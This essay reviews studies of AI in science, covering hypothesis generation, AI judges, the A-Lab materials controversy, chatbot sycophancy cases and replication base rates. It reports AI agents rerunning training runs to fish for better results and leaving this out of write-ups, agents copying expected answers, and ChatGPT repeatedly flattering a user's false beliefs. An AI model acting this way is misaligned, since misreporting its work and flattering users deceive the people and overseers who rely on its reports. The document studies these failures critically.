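Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, studied what hypotheses language models propose for real scientific puzzles. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and extracted the puzzle, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses from each. After discarding cases where the background revealed the hypotheses, they gave each puzzle and its background to 26 language models and asked each model for as many hypotheses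 as the preprint's authors had stated. Seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The researchers also invited the authors to rate five AI-generated hypotheses about their own paper for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say whether they would pursue them. A total of 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people.

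About 0.8 per cent of the human papers contained a substantive null hypothesis, a prediction that some expected effect is absent. Every model proposed such hypotheses far less often. For 90.6 per cent of the papers that contained one, no model proposed one. Giving the models the paper's introduction or letting them search the web did not close the gap.

The authors had an advantage because they knew their own preliminary results. A rate of 0.8 per cent is also a weak standard, and proposing a null hypothesis is different from running a control. An agent that only predicts effects can still test each one properly, but it will rarely set out to show that an accepted effect is missing, as Redfield's group did with the arsenic in GFAJ-1's DNA.

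Bao and colleagues suspect that models propose few null hypotheses because of their training data, since journals publish few null results. Training models to please their users is a less likely cause, because models without that training did not consistently propose more nulls. The researchers also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science, where the share of abstracts with no null statement had been falling but rose after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. AI polishing alone probably did not cause the rise, because the share of null statements stayed the same when the researchers had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts. The timing suggests that AI contributed, but the researchers did not know which authors had used it.

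The models did better on variety. Ordinary chat models tended to suggest similar ideas, but the reasoning models' hypotheses were as diverse as the human authors'. However, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two fields of natural science. Both results could be right, because models may give similar answers to any one question and still produce varied hypotheses across thousands of questions.

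The scientists' own choices may narrow the range again. They were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, and they gave a hypothesis's probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, however highly they rated them. All the respondents knew the ideas came from AI, which may have affected their answers.

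### Judges that like nearly everything

Bao and colleagues then asked three AI systems to rate the hypotheses on the same scales. No system's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale, so the best accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The scientists gave weak hypotheses very low marks, but the AI systems rated almost all of them slightly above the middle of the scale. Telling the systems to use the extremes barely changed this.

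Two of the judges also compared the AI hypotheses with the authors' own, and both rated the AI ones as more novel. On a nine-point scale, one gave them 7.30 against 6.20 for the human ideas, and the other 6.67 against 4.36. The scientists had rated only AI hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether this preference was wrong. But if a company used such a judge to choose between human and machine proposals, the machine proposals would have an advantage that no one had shown to be deserved.

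This weakness can be partly corrected. The researchers trained a smaller model on the scientists' ratings and gave it pairs of hypotheses it had not seen. In biology, it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel 69 per cent of the time. Pairs of conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 per cent of the time, though judging whole papers is a different task. A model trained this way learns scientists' current preferences, so one trained in 1969 might have favoured polywater, as many chemists did.

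### Three hypotheses from KOSMOS

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three hypotheses about radiation biology from KOSMOS, an AI research agent. For each one, they asked how often randomly chosen genes would do as well as the ones KOSMOS had picked.

KOSMOS had proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps control damaged cells. The dataset had only four suitable cell lines. The correlation was −0.40, the opposite of the predicted direction, and 75.6 per cent of random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong. Four cell lines could not have supported the claim by the usual standard, which requires that a result this strong would turn up by chance less than one time in twenty. Four things can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation, positive or negative,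 would turn up by chance one time in twelve. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but "unsupported" is fairer with so little data.

Another hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before radiation would predict how 16 breast cancer cell lines responded to it. About a third of random genes did at least as well as OGT. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39 per cent of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count this as a well-supported discovery.

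But the auditors tested CDO1 on the same data that KOSMOS had analysed. If 0.39 per cent of genes correlate as strongly, that is about 78 of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes. An agent that searched the whole dataset for a strong correlation would be sure to find one, and the auditors would then confirm that it was strong. KOSMOS also drew on the literature, so it may not have picked CDO1 this way. Testing CDO1 on new cell lines would show whether the correlation holds beyond this dataset.

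The last claim was that the activity of 12 genes could predict which prostate cancer patients would relapse after treatment. In 248 patients, the 12 genes ranked pairs of patients in the right order 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Fewer than 2 per cent of random 12-gene sets did better on this measure, but 37 per cent showed at least as large a difference in risk. The auditors judged the result uncertain and suspected that the genes mostly reflected how fast the tumour cells were dividing, which doctors already know is important.

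All three claims came with a coherent biological explanation. The audit needed only public data, some statistics and the idea of testing random genes.

### Reruns left out of the write-up

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised processors. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen. Sol's best result, adjusted for the extra time its method took, was 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. Fable's technique gave no improvement.

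Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a method does nothing and scores vary at random between runs, the best of ten runs will still be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a reader who sees only that run will think the method worked. The agents' transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both also presented their methods in detail as new, although the methods did little and drew on existing work.

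Rhine left out his low scores in good faith. It is hard to say whether Fable acted in anything like good faith. Owen and Bye do not decide whether it was cheating, confused or incoherent, but whichever it was, somebody had to check every result by hand.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found nearly the opposite behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the AI-written ones, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with bold claims and dropped them when they failed tests. One agent ran a comparison with a rival method that overturned its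 own main finding, which Davis and Barnes never did.

The agents gave up on promising ideas too soon. They tested them on small or artificial datasets, found no effect, and reported its absence as a finding. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called it a "huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that there were no usable ones. Bao's models rarely predicted a null result, but these agents were too ready to report one. A mistaken null result does less harm than a false discovery if someone else tries the idea again, but a confident negative paper makes another attempt less likely.

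The agents' own AI reviewing program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to the same experiments. They gave too much weight to the one outside AI reviewing tool that rated their early drafts favorably, and cited its approval in their final reports.

The difference between the two studies may come from the task. Epoch's agents had a score to beat, and rerunning raises a score. The agents in the other study had to satisfy a reviewer who would read the whole paper. This is a guess, because the studies also used different models and each had only a few runs.

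### Forty-one new materials in 17 days

The nearest recent parallel to polywater came from the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database that includes crystals nobody has made but calculations predict to be stable. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Machine-learning models then identified what had formed and, if necessary, another program suggested a new recipe. According to Chemistry World, the laboratory ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days.

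The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter from the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at particular angles. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, a chemist proposes a structure, calculates its peaks and adjusts its details until the calculated peaks fit the measured ones. The A-Lab did this automatically. A different structure may fit equally well, so a good fit does not prove that the proposed structure is correct.

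Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised doubts soon after the paper appeared. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes a letter he sent to *Nature*, in which he pointed to calculated patterns that looked nothing like the measured ones. He and six colleagues then went through every claimed product, including two that had needed human help. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials at all. Of the 36 samples that the A-Lab team classed as full successes, they found fault with 35, many of them on more than one count:

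- In 24, nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted arrangement, and a known compound with a more random arrangement was the likelier product.
- In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the data too badly to support any conclusion.
- In 8, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- In 3, the compound was already in the standard database of known crystals.

The most common fault concerns order. The Materials Project lists crystals in which every element has its own fixed positions, but in real powders similar elements often share positions at random. Mg₃NiO₄, which the team made with some human help, shows the difference. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the mixed crystal changes steadily from one to the other. If x is the share of magnesium among the metal atoms, the spacing in ångströms is about

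a = 4.172 + 0.042x.

The A-Lab's sample had a spacing of 4.203, which gives x ≈ 0.74, close to the 0.75 in its recipe. A random mixture of the two oxides would have this spacing, and chemists had studied such mixtures for years. An ordered crystal could have the same spacing, but it should also produce a peak near 21 degrees, and the sample had none.

The diffraction test could not have worked for some targets. Five of the claimed compounds were lead-antimony oxides with some of the antimony replaced by another metal, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. In two of them the other metal was tin or indium, which have almost as many electrons as antimony, so X-rays can barely distinguish them from it. Leeman and colleagues noted that the ancient Egyptians used a related yellow pigment, which people had since lost and rediscovered several times, and they counted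 A-lab's work as the latest rediscovery.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab team, replied on LinkedIn. Chemistry in Australia quotes him as saying that a human could certainly do "a higher-quality refinement", but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This was a reasonable defence of the laboratory, but it did not answer the objection that the materials were not new.

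More than a year after the original paper, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had re-examined the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked that work. They dropped one target because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. The paper's title, which used to refer to "novel materials", is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. A one-sentence summary in the corrected version still credits the laboratory with 41 novel compounds.

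The two sides are closer than their counts suggest. The A-Lab team counts a disordered version of a target as a success, and the critics say most of those versions were already known. These positions are compatible, but the two sides still disagree about some individual samples. The team says the data for these samples fit only if the target is present, whereas the critics had found a fit with known compounds.

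As with polywater, honest and competent people misidentified a real substance. The correction was easier in one respect, because the critics could recover the data by tracing the published graphs and needed neither the robots nor the powders. But seven specialists took about two months to examine 43 samples, or roughly 250 a year, while the A-Lab at its 2023 pace could have claimed about 880 new compounds a year.

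Similar mistakes have happened since. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) mentions a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that a generative AI model proposed. Another group had made the disordered form of this compound in 1971.

### Three hundred hours with a chatbot

The A-Lab's errors came from software that analysed data badly. A chatbot can also sustain a false belief by agreeing with the person who holds it. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

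The best-documented case began the following month. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported it in the *New York Times* that August, using the full transcript. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over the next 21 days he talked to it for about 300 hours and came to believe that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him. It encouraged him to warn the authorities, and when experts did not answer his messages, it told him this was because his findings were so serious.

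Brooks finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real close to zero. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both went along with it much as ChatGPT had. Starting a fresh conversation therefore probably helped Brooks more than switching chatbots did. A second opinion is worth little when whoever gives it has already absorbed the first, as Latimer found after three weeks with Allison.

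The *Wall Street Journal* reported a similar case in July 2025. Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man in Wisconsin, asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel, and it told him the theory was sound. He became convinced he had made a breakthrough, and doctors treated him in hospital for manic episodes.

Neither man was a working scientist, and neither persuaded a field, so these are not cases of pathological science. Two cases also can't show how often this happens, but they do show that someone can ask for criticism repeatedly and in good faith and still not get any. An AI system is available at any hour, which Blondlot's few agreeable colleagues in Nancy presumably were not.

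### Hypotheses that survived the laboratory

AI has also proposed ideas that later worked. Bisht and colleagues, who doubt that current agents can make discoveries on their own, cite a drug candidate that an agent called Robin proposed for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and then chose drugs to try. People ran the experiments, and ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, increased the clearing in cultured cells. It is not yet known whether the drug helps patients.

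In 2025 Google gave its AI co-scientist a problem that José Penadés of Imperial College London had solved but not published. His team had found that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by picking up tails from different viruses. The system ranked that explanation first. A 2023 paper by the same team gave it some help by describing the DNA as taking viral tails. Still, Penadés's unpublished experiments could not have influenced the answer, so this is a better test than the audit of CDO1.

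Materials science has successes too. Helix (2026) reports that in 2025 an international group led from Singapore made two new crystals that its machine-learning models had predicted. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a model trained on a laboratory's unpublished failed experiments outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals. The failures were useful because laboratories rarely publish such results.

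Di Gianluca and colleagues give a better idea of the success rate because they report every attempt. They took 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so and tried to make them by melting the elements together in an electric arc. The databases rely mainly on quantum-mechanical calculations and increasingly on machine learning. Three attempts produced compounds that nobody had reported before, with an ordered structure predicted in at least one database. Ten produced disordered versions of the predicted crystal, the most common fault in the A-Lab's results. Many of the others separated into mixtures. Three more targets formed compounds that were already in the literature, one of which the Materials Project had labelled "theoretical".

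Some of these failures were predictable. A separate model estimates how likely a compound's atoms are to be disordered from its formula alone. It put the chance at 20 per cent or less for the three new compounds and above 50 per cent for nine of the ten disordered ones. Another group, Gautier and colleagues, had made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by sticking to one family that chemists understood well. The success rate can therefore be higher than three in 34, but anyone who announced all 34 compounds from the calculations would have been wrong about most of them.

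### Langmuir's symptoms in software

Langmuir's first symptom was an effect that does not grow with its cause. Researchers can check for it only if they can increase the cause, as they can with a lamp or a current, and most of these claims involve no such cause. The nearest equivalent is in Epoch's test, where the apparent improvement came from the number of reruns and would have been about the same for any useless method.

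The problem of effects at the limit of detection carries over to AI-generated research. KOSMOS based a biological explanation on four cell lines, and an agent can search a large dataset for faint patterns faster than any person. But the A-Lab's diffraction peaks were often strong and clear, and the mistake was in interpreting them.

Claims of great accuracy are now a poor warning sign, because software routinely reports results to several decimal places. The A-Lab calculated the percentage of target material in each powder, even where its model had missed some of the largest peaks in the X-ray diffraction pattern.

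Far-fetched theories appear almost only in the chatbot conversations. KOSMOS's ideas were conventional, and the A-Lab's compounds were plausible partly because chemists had already made something very close to them. Errors in such ordinary claims are harder to catch because the claims attract less scrutiny. Nobody will check a claim about OGT with the effort Wood made when he crossed the Atlantic to investigate N-rays.

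ChatGPT gave Brooks excuses made up on the spot. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had a milder response to criticism. They narrowed their claims and added caveats. Narrower claims are at least more likely to be true, but the papers became very hard to read.

The last symptom, a rise and fall in the number of supporters, can occur only when a community argues about one claim. It will never appear in a thousand small false results that each have one author and no critics.

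Selective analysis of many runs has largely taken the place of the faint glow. Barnes strained to see flashes in the dark, and his expectations affected each count. A computer's count doesn't depend on what it expects, but somebody or something still chooses which count to report. If an effect does not exist and an agent tries n independent analyses, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 per cent threshold is

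1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 64 per cent for 20 analyses and more than 99 per cent for 100. A careful person might need months to run 100 analyses, and would probably remember having done so. An agent can do it in an afternoon and write up only the one that worked.

An agent usually leaves a record, however. Nobody can recover the photographs that Blondlot's team rejected, or what Barnes was thinking when he ignored a bright flash. Owen and Bye read Fable's saved transcript and so could show that Fable had been fishing.

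## Replication and the number of hypotheses that can be tested

A saved transcript can show that an agent fished for a result, but the hypothesis may still be true. Finding out requires another test, which in most sciences takes samples, instruments and time. *Scaling Science* (2026) points out that chemical reactions and cell cultures limit how fast a laboratory can work, however quickly software proposes hypotheses. Agents may therefore propose far more than laboratories can test. Confidence in a positive result should depend on how likely the hypothesis was to be true before testing, and on whether a second test can catch the mistakes of the first.

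### What a positive result is worth

The base rate is the share of hypotheses entering a test that are true. The test's power is the chance that it detects an effect that exists, and its false-positive rate is the chance that it reports one that doesn't. The chance that a positive result is true is then

(base rate × power) / (base rate × power + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

Suppose the power is 0.8 and the false-positive rate is 5 per cent. If one hypothesis in ten is true, the chance is

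(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.080 / 0.125 = 0.64.

If only one in a hundred is true, it is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0080 / 0.0575 = 0.14.

The experiments are equally good in both cases, but in the second there are 99 false hypotheses for every true one, and each false one has a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test.

If 100 out of 10,000 hypotheses are true, the first test gives a positive result for 80 of the true ones and 495 of the false ones, so a hypothesis that passes has a 0.14 chance of being true. A second, independent test is also positive for 64 of the 80 and about 25 of the 495. Of the 89 hypotheses that pass both tests, 64 are true, which raises the chance to 0.72.

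If both laboratories bought a reagent from the same contaminated supply, and the contamination repeats half of all the false positives, about 248 false hypotheses pass again because of the reagent and about 12 others pass by luck. Of the 324 hypotheses that pass both tests, 64 are true, a proportion of 0.20. A third test with the same reagent would lower the proportion to 0.17, with about 51 true hypotheses and 248 false ones passing. It falls because real effects sometimes fail a test by bad luck, while the false positives caused by the reagent always recur in this example. A third test with a clean reagent would instead raise the proportion to 0.80.

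The confirmations of water memory shared a flaw, since every laboratory counted cells by eye. Many of the repeated polywater samples also shared one, since they came from the same kind of glass tube. OPERA's test with shorter pulses relied on the same loose connector as its original measurement, whereas ICARUS used a different clock connection. In none of these cases could anyone have estimated beforehand how much error the experiments shared, because people learned which flaw mattered only when they found it.

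### A thousand tests a year

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut the list to forty. The programme picks six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. The other 9,998 candidates drop out before anyone measures them, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how well the simulations and the people choose.

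A simpler example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a field can run 1,000 tests a year, with the same power and false-positive rate as before. Its scientists propose 1,000 hypotheses, 10 per cent of them true, and test them all. AI then adds 9,000 more hypotheses, but the field can still run only 1,000 tests.

| Added hypotheses, and how the field chooses | True ones tested | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
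|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% true, choice at random | 19 | 15 | 49 | 24% |
| 1% true, AI ideas always preferred | 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 1% true, half of all true ones rank in the top tenth | 95 | 76 | 45 | 63% |
| 1% true, four-fifths of all true ones rank in the top tenth | 152 | 122 | 42 | 74% |
| 20% true, choice at random | 190 | 152 | 41 | 79% |

The fairly good ranking in the fourth row puts half of the true hypotheses in the top tenth, where chance would put only a tenth of them. Even so, the field only returns to about where it started. The third row is more plausible than it looks, because the AI judges in Bao's study favoured AI hypotheses.

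In the last row, AI ideas are better than human ones, and having more of them helps even if nobody can rank them. Something like this may have happened in a search for drugs against liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs to test, and the company's AI co-scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, but two of the AI's three did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if two of the five drugs work and the five were divided at random, both would be among the AI's three 30 per cent of the time.

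### Can AI rank hypotheses before anyone tests them?

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models to predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, to keep the answers out of the models' training data. The models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time, and human experts about 20 per cent.

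The human experts, though, were much better at judging when their predictions would be right. They were right about 5 per cent of the time when they thought nobody could predict the result without doing the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time when they thought it was easy to predict. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time whichever rating they gave. A laboratory could use the experts' ratings to decide which experiments to skip, but the models' ratings would not have helped. Companies have since replaced the models in this test, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may have better judgement, but finding out is expensive. Preparing the questions took 7,380 hours of expert work and $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 each, not counting the experiments, which other people had already paid for.

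*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) gave a model the background to a published paper, then measured how well the model predicted the wording of each of sixteen hypotheses, including the paper's own. This worked better than asking a model to judge the hypotheses, but DeBardeleben notes that it was still far from reliable. Such a score also favours hypotheses that fit the model's training data, so it would probably have ranked Shechtman's forbidden symmetry near the bottom.

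Training can improve a ranking. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark could beat much larger models. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) trained a model to propose hypotheses in the life sciences, and 6.3 per cent of them matched research published after the model's training data ended, compared with 2.5 per cent for GPT-6 and 2.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But a match shows only that some researcher thought the idea worth pursuing.

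### Rerunning an analysis

AI agents are already good at reproducing results, which requires only a computer. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproducing a result, which uses the original data, from replicating it, which uses new data.

In the easiest form of replication, the agent runs the original study's code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code completed 93 per cent of 221 tasks correctly and got everything right for 78 per cent of the papers. The figures for Codex were 62 and 36 per cent. In 2024, the best agent had scored 19 per cent on the hardest part of an earlier benchmark. Almost all the tasks came from results that the researchers had already reproduced three times by hand, so these figures measure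 the agents' skill, not how reproducible social science is.

Both agents recognised all ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. When the researchers also supplied the published paper, Claude Code recognised only 63 per cent, because it tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that it couldn't compute one. Benveniste's staff had a similar problem when they knew the first count before making the second, so an agent that checks a result should not see the expected answer beforehand.

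Kohler and colleagues gave AI agents the data and a description of the method for 48 papers, without the results or the code, so the agents had to write the analysis themselves. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right 85 to 91 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing "positive" would have scored 68 per cent. When agents went wrong, the most common cause seemed to be that the paper had left something out. For example, one paper never gave the code number for Democrats in its data, and an agent guessed wrong. However, another AI system assigned these causes, and human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 they checked.

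Reproducing a result from the same data is useful, but it doesn't change the base-rate calculation, because a faithful rerun also repeats any fluke of the sample. In the earlier example, all 80 true positives and all 495 false ones would pass, so the chance that a positive result is true would stay at 0.14. Rerunning the code can expose a programming error or an invented number, and trying other reasonable analyses on the same data can expose a result that someone found by trying analyses until one worked. Neither check would have caught Barnes's mistake, because it was in the counts themselves.

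### Repeating the study

Replication is much slower. In 2019 DARPA, a US defence research agency, began funding SCORE, a programme to test published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that SCORE researchers sampled 3,900 papers, made 1,500 eligible for replication, and finished replicating 164. The programme as a whole involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

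About 49 per cent of the 164 papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant effect of the same kind. Other definitions of success gave figures from 29 to 75 per cent. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Earlier projects had similar results. Zimmer (2026) writes in the *New York Times* that researchers matched the original result for 39 per cent of 100 psychology papers and for fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments.

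These figures allow a rough guess at the base rate. If half of published positive results are true, then true and false positives are equally common, and with the power and false-positive rate used above,

0.8 × base rate = 0.05 × (1 − base rate),

which gives a base rate of about 6 per cent. The real one could well be higher. Authors who tried several analyses had a false-positive rate above 5 per cent, and some of the failed replications probably concerned real effects that were weaker than first reported or depended on circumstances.

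*Across the social sciences, half of research doesn't replicate* (*Science*, 2026) reports that there is still no reliable way to predict which findings will fail to replicate, although DARPA had hoped that AI could learn to do it. Reliable predictions would help researchers decide which papers to check.

Some replication doesn't require new experiments. SCORE's replications included studies that used existing data the original authors had not used, and these succeeded about as often as those that collected new data. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can find such data and run the analysis. This would help most in economics, education and sociology, where large surveys and government records already exist. It would help less with a new alloy or drug, because usually nobody has repeated the original measurements yet.

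### Robots as testers

Automated laboratories could supply more of those measurements. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them, and Britain has an £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. Google DeepMind, which is investing in such laboratories, concedes that they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage. Automation also doesn't shorten the time cells need to grow.

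Running more tests may not help if the tests become less accurate. The A-Lab's robots could make powders faster than its software could reliably identify them. Suppose an automated laboratory tests 10,000 hypotheses a year, of which 10 per cent are true. If its tests detect 80 per cent of true effects and have a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, it will report 800 true effects and 1,800 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the effects it reports will be false.

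The same laboratory would be valuable as a first filter. If a careful laboratory picks 1,000 of those 2,600 positive results and tests them again, about 308 will be true. It will confirm about 246 of these, along with about 35 false ones. Without the robots, its 1,000 tests would have found 80 true effects. This works only if the careful laboratory doesn't repeat the robots' mistakes. A second laboratory that analysed the A-Lab's diffraction patterns with the same software would have made the same errors.

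### When everyone uses the same models

Dozens of research groups may soon rely on the same three or four models to choose hypotheses, write analysis code and interpret the results. Their mistakes would then be correlated, and counting the groups would exaggerate the evidence. If n estimates are equally reliable, and any two have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as the average of

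n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten groups are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand groups are worth about 2. Nobody has measured ρ for real research groups that use the same model, and it surely varies with the task. But DeBardeleben warns that even different models can agree on the same error if they learned from the same data.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for signs of narrowing in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. One language model identified the papers that used AI methods, and another placed every paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. The researchers then took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its most distant paper. This distance was 4.6 per cent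 shorter for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, and some of them lay very close together, which suggests that people were doing overlapping work without knowing it.

The 4.6 per cent difference is small and depends on a single outlying paper in each batch, though a second measure also found AI papers more concentrated. The study can't show that AI caused the narrowing. It also covers 1980 to 2025, so most of the AI in it is older machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than chatbots or research agents.

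Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping work could help with replication, as it did with LK-99, where laboratories made their own samples. But they found that AI papers gathered mainly where data were already plentiful. Groups that choose a topic because it has a good dataset will tend to use that dataset and inherit any flaw in it. James Evans, a co-author of the study, has warned of "methodological monocultures", according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

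DeBardeleben suggests giving the same problem to several models that start from different assumptions, and reserving some laboratory time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind a whole programme. The second suggestion is stronger because an experiment can reveal a mistake even if all the models agree. A whole list of plausible-looking projects can rest on the same mistake, as the proposed structures for polywater did.

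### Could AI slow science down?

*Could AI slow science?*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI may slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by most available measures the pace of important discoveries stayed constant or fell, which they call the production-progress paradox. One possible reason is that scientists can read only so much, so when more papers are published, they fall back on work that is already famous and new ideas have more trouble getting noticed. If so, tools that help scientists write more papers would not speed up progress and could slow it.

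They also expect more errors. In their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a submission to two US senators, they report finding flaws in the use of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A common flaw is that some of the data meant for testing a model was also used to train it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Finally, they worry that accurate predictions could lead scientists to keep a wrong theory, as astronomers for centuries kept the theory that the Earth was at the centre of the universe.

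The argument has weak points. Progress is hard to measure, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, and the apparent slowdown began long before language models. Overproduction is only one possible explanation. If good ideas are simply getting harder to find, more help finding them could be what science needs. AI can also help check results. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend tools that find errors in scientific code, and agents have become much better at reproducing analyses since they wrote.

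A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different objection, that the essay presents itself as an answer to people who expect future AI to transform science but discusses systems like those of July 2025. The objection is stronger now, at least in mathematics, where AI has since solved problems that people had worked on for decades. It is weaker where research has to wait for a beamline or a cell culture. DeBardeleben assumes that AI will do nearly all computer-based scientific work better than people, and still concludes that AI can't supply a measurement nobody has made.

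How much the queue matters depends on the field. If thinking takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and AI reduces that time to nothing, the project goes

1 / (1 − p)

times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that intellectual work makes up 90 per cent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so AI could make it ten times as fast. If experiments take up half of the time in a biology project, free thinking can only double its speed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects far more. As Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, quotes him, AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

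That may be possible, because better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can compare past results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could match, and so design a more informative next experiment. If the biology project needed only a fifth of its experiments, it would go ten times as fast. But somebody would have to know which experiments to skip, and in the *SciPredict* test only the human experts could tell which results were predictable.

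## Claims that a machine can check

A computer can now check many new mathematical proofs without human help. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. About 45 per cent of the papers came with code that a program called Lean can check step by step. Readers of those papers can rely on that check instead of trusting the model or its prose, but they still have to make sure that the code proves the theorem stated in the paper.

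### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

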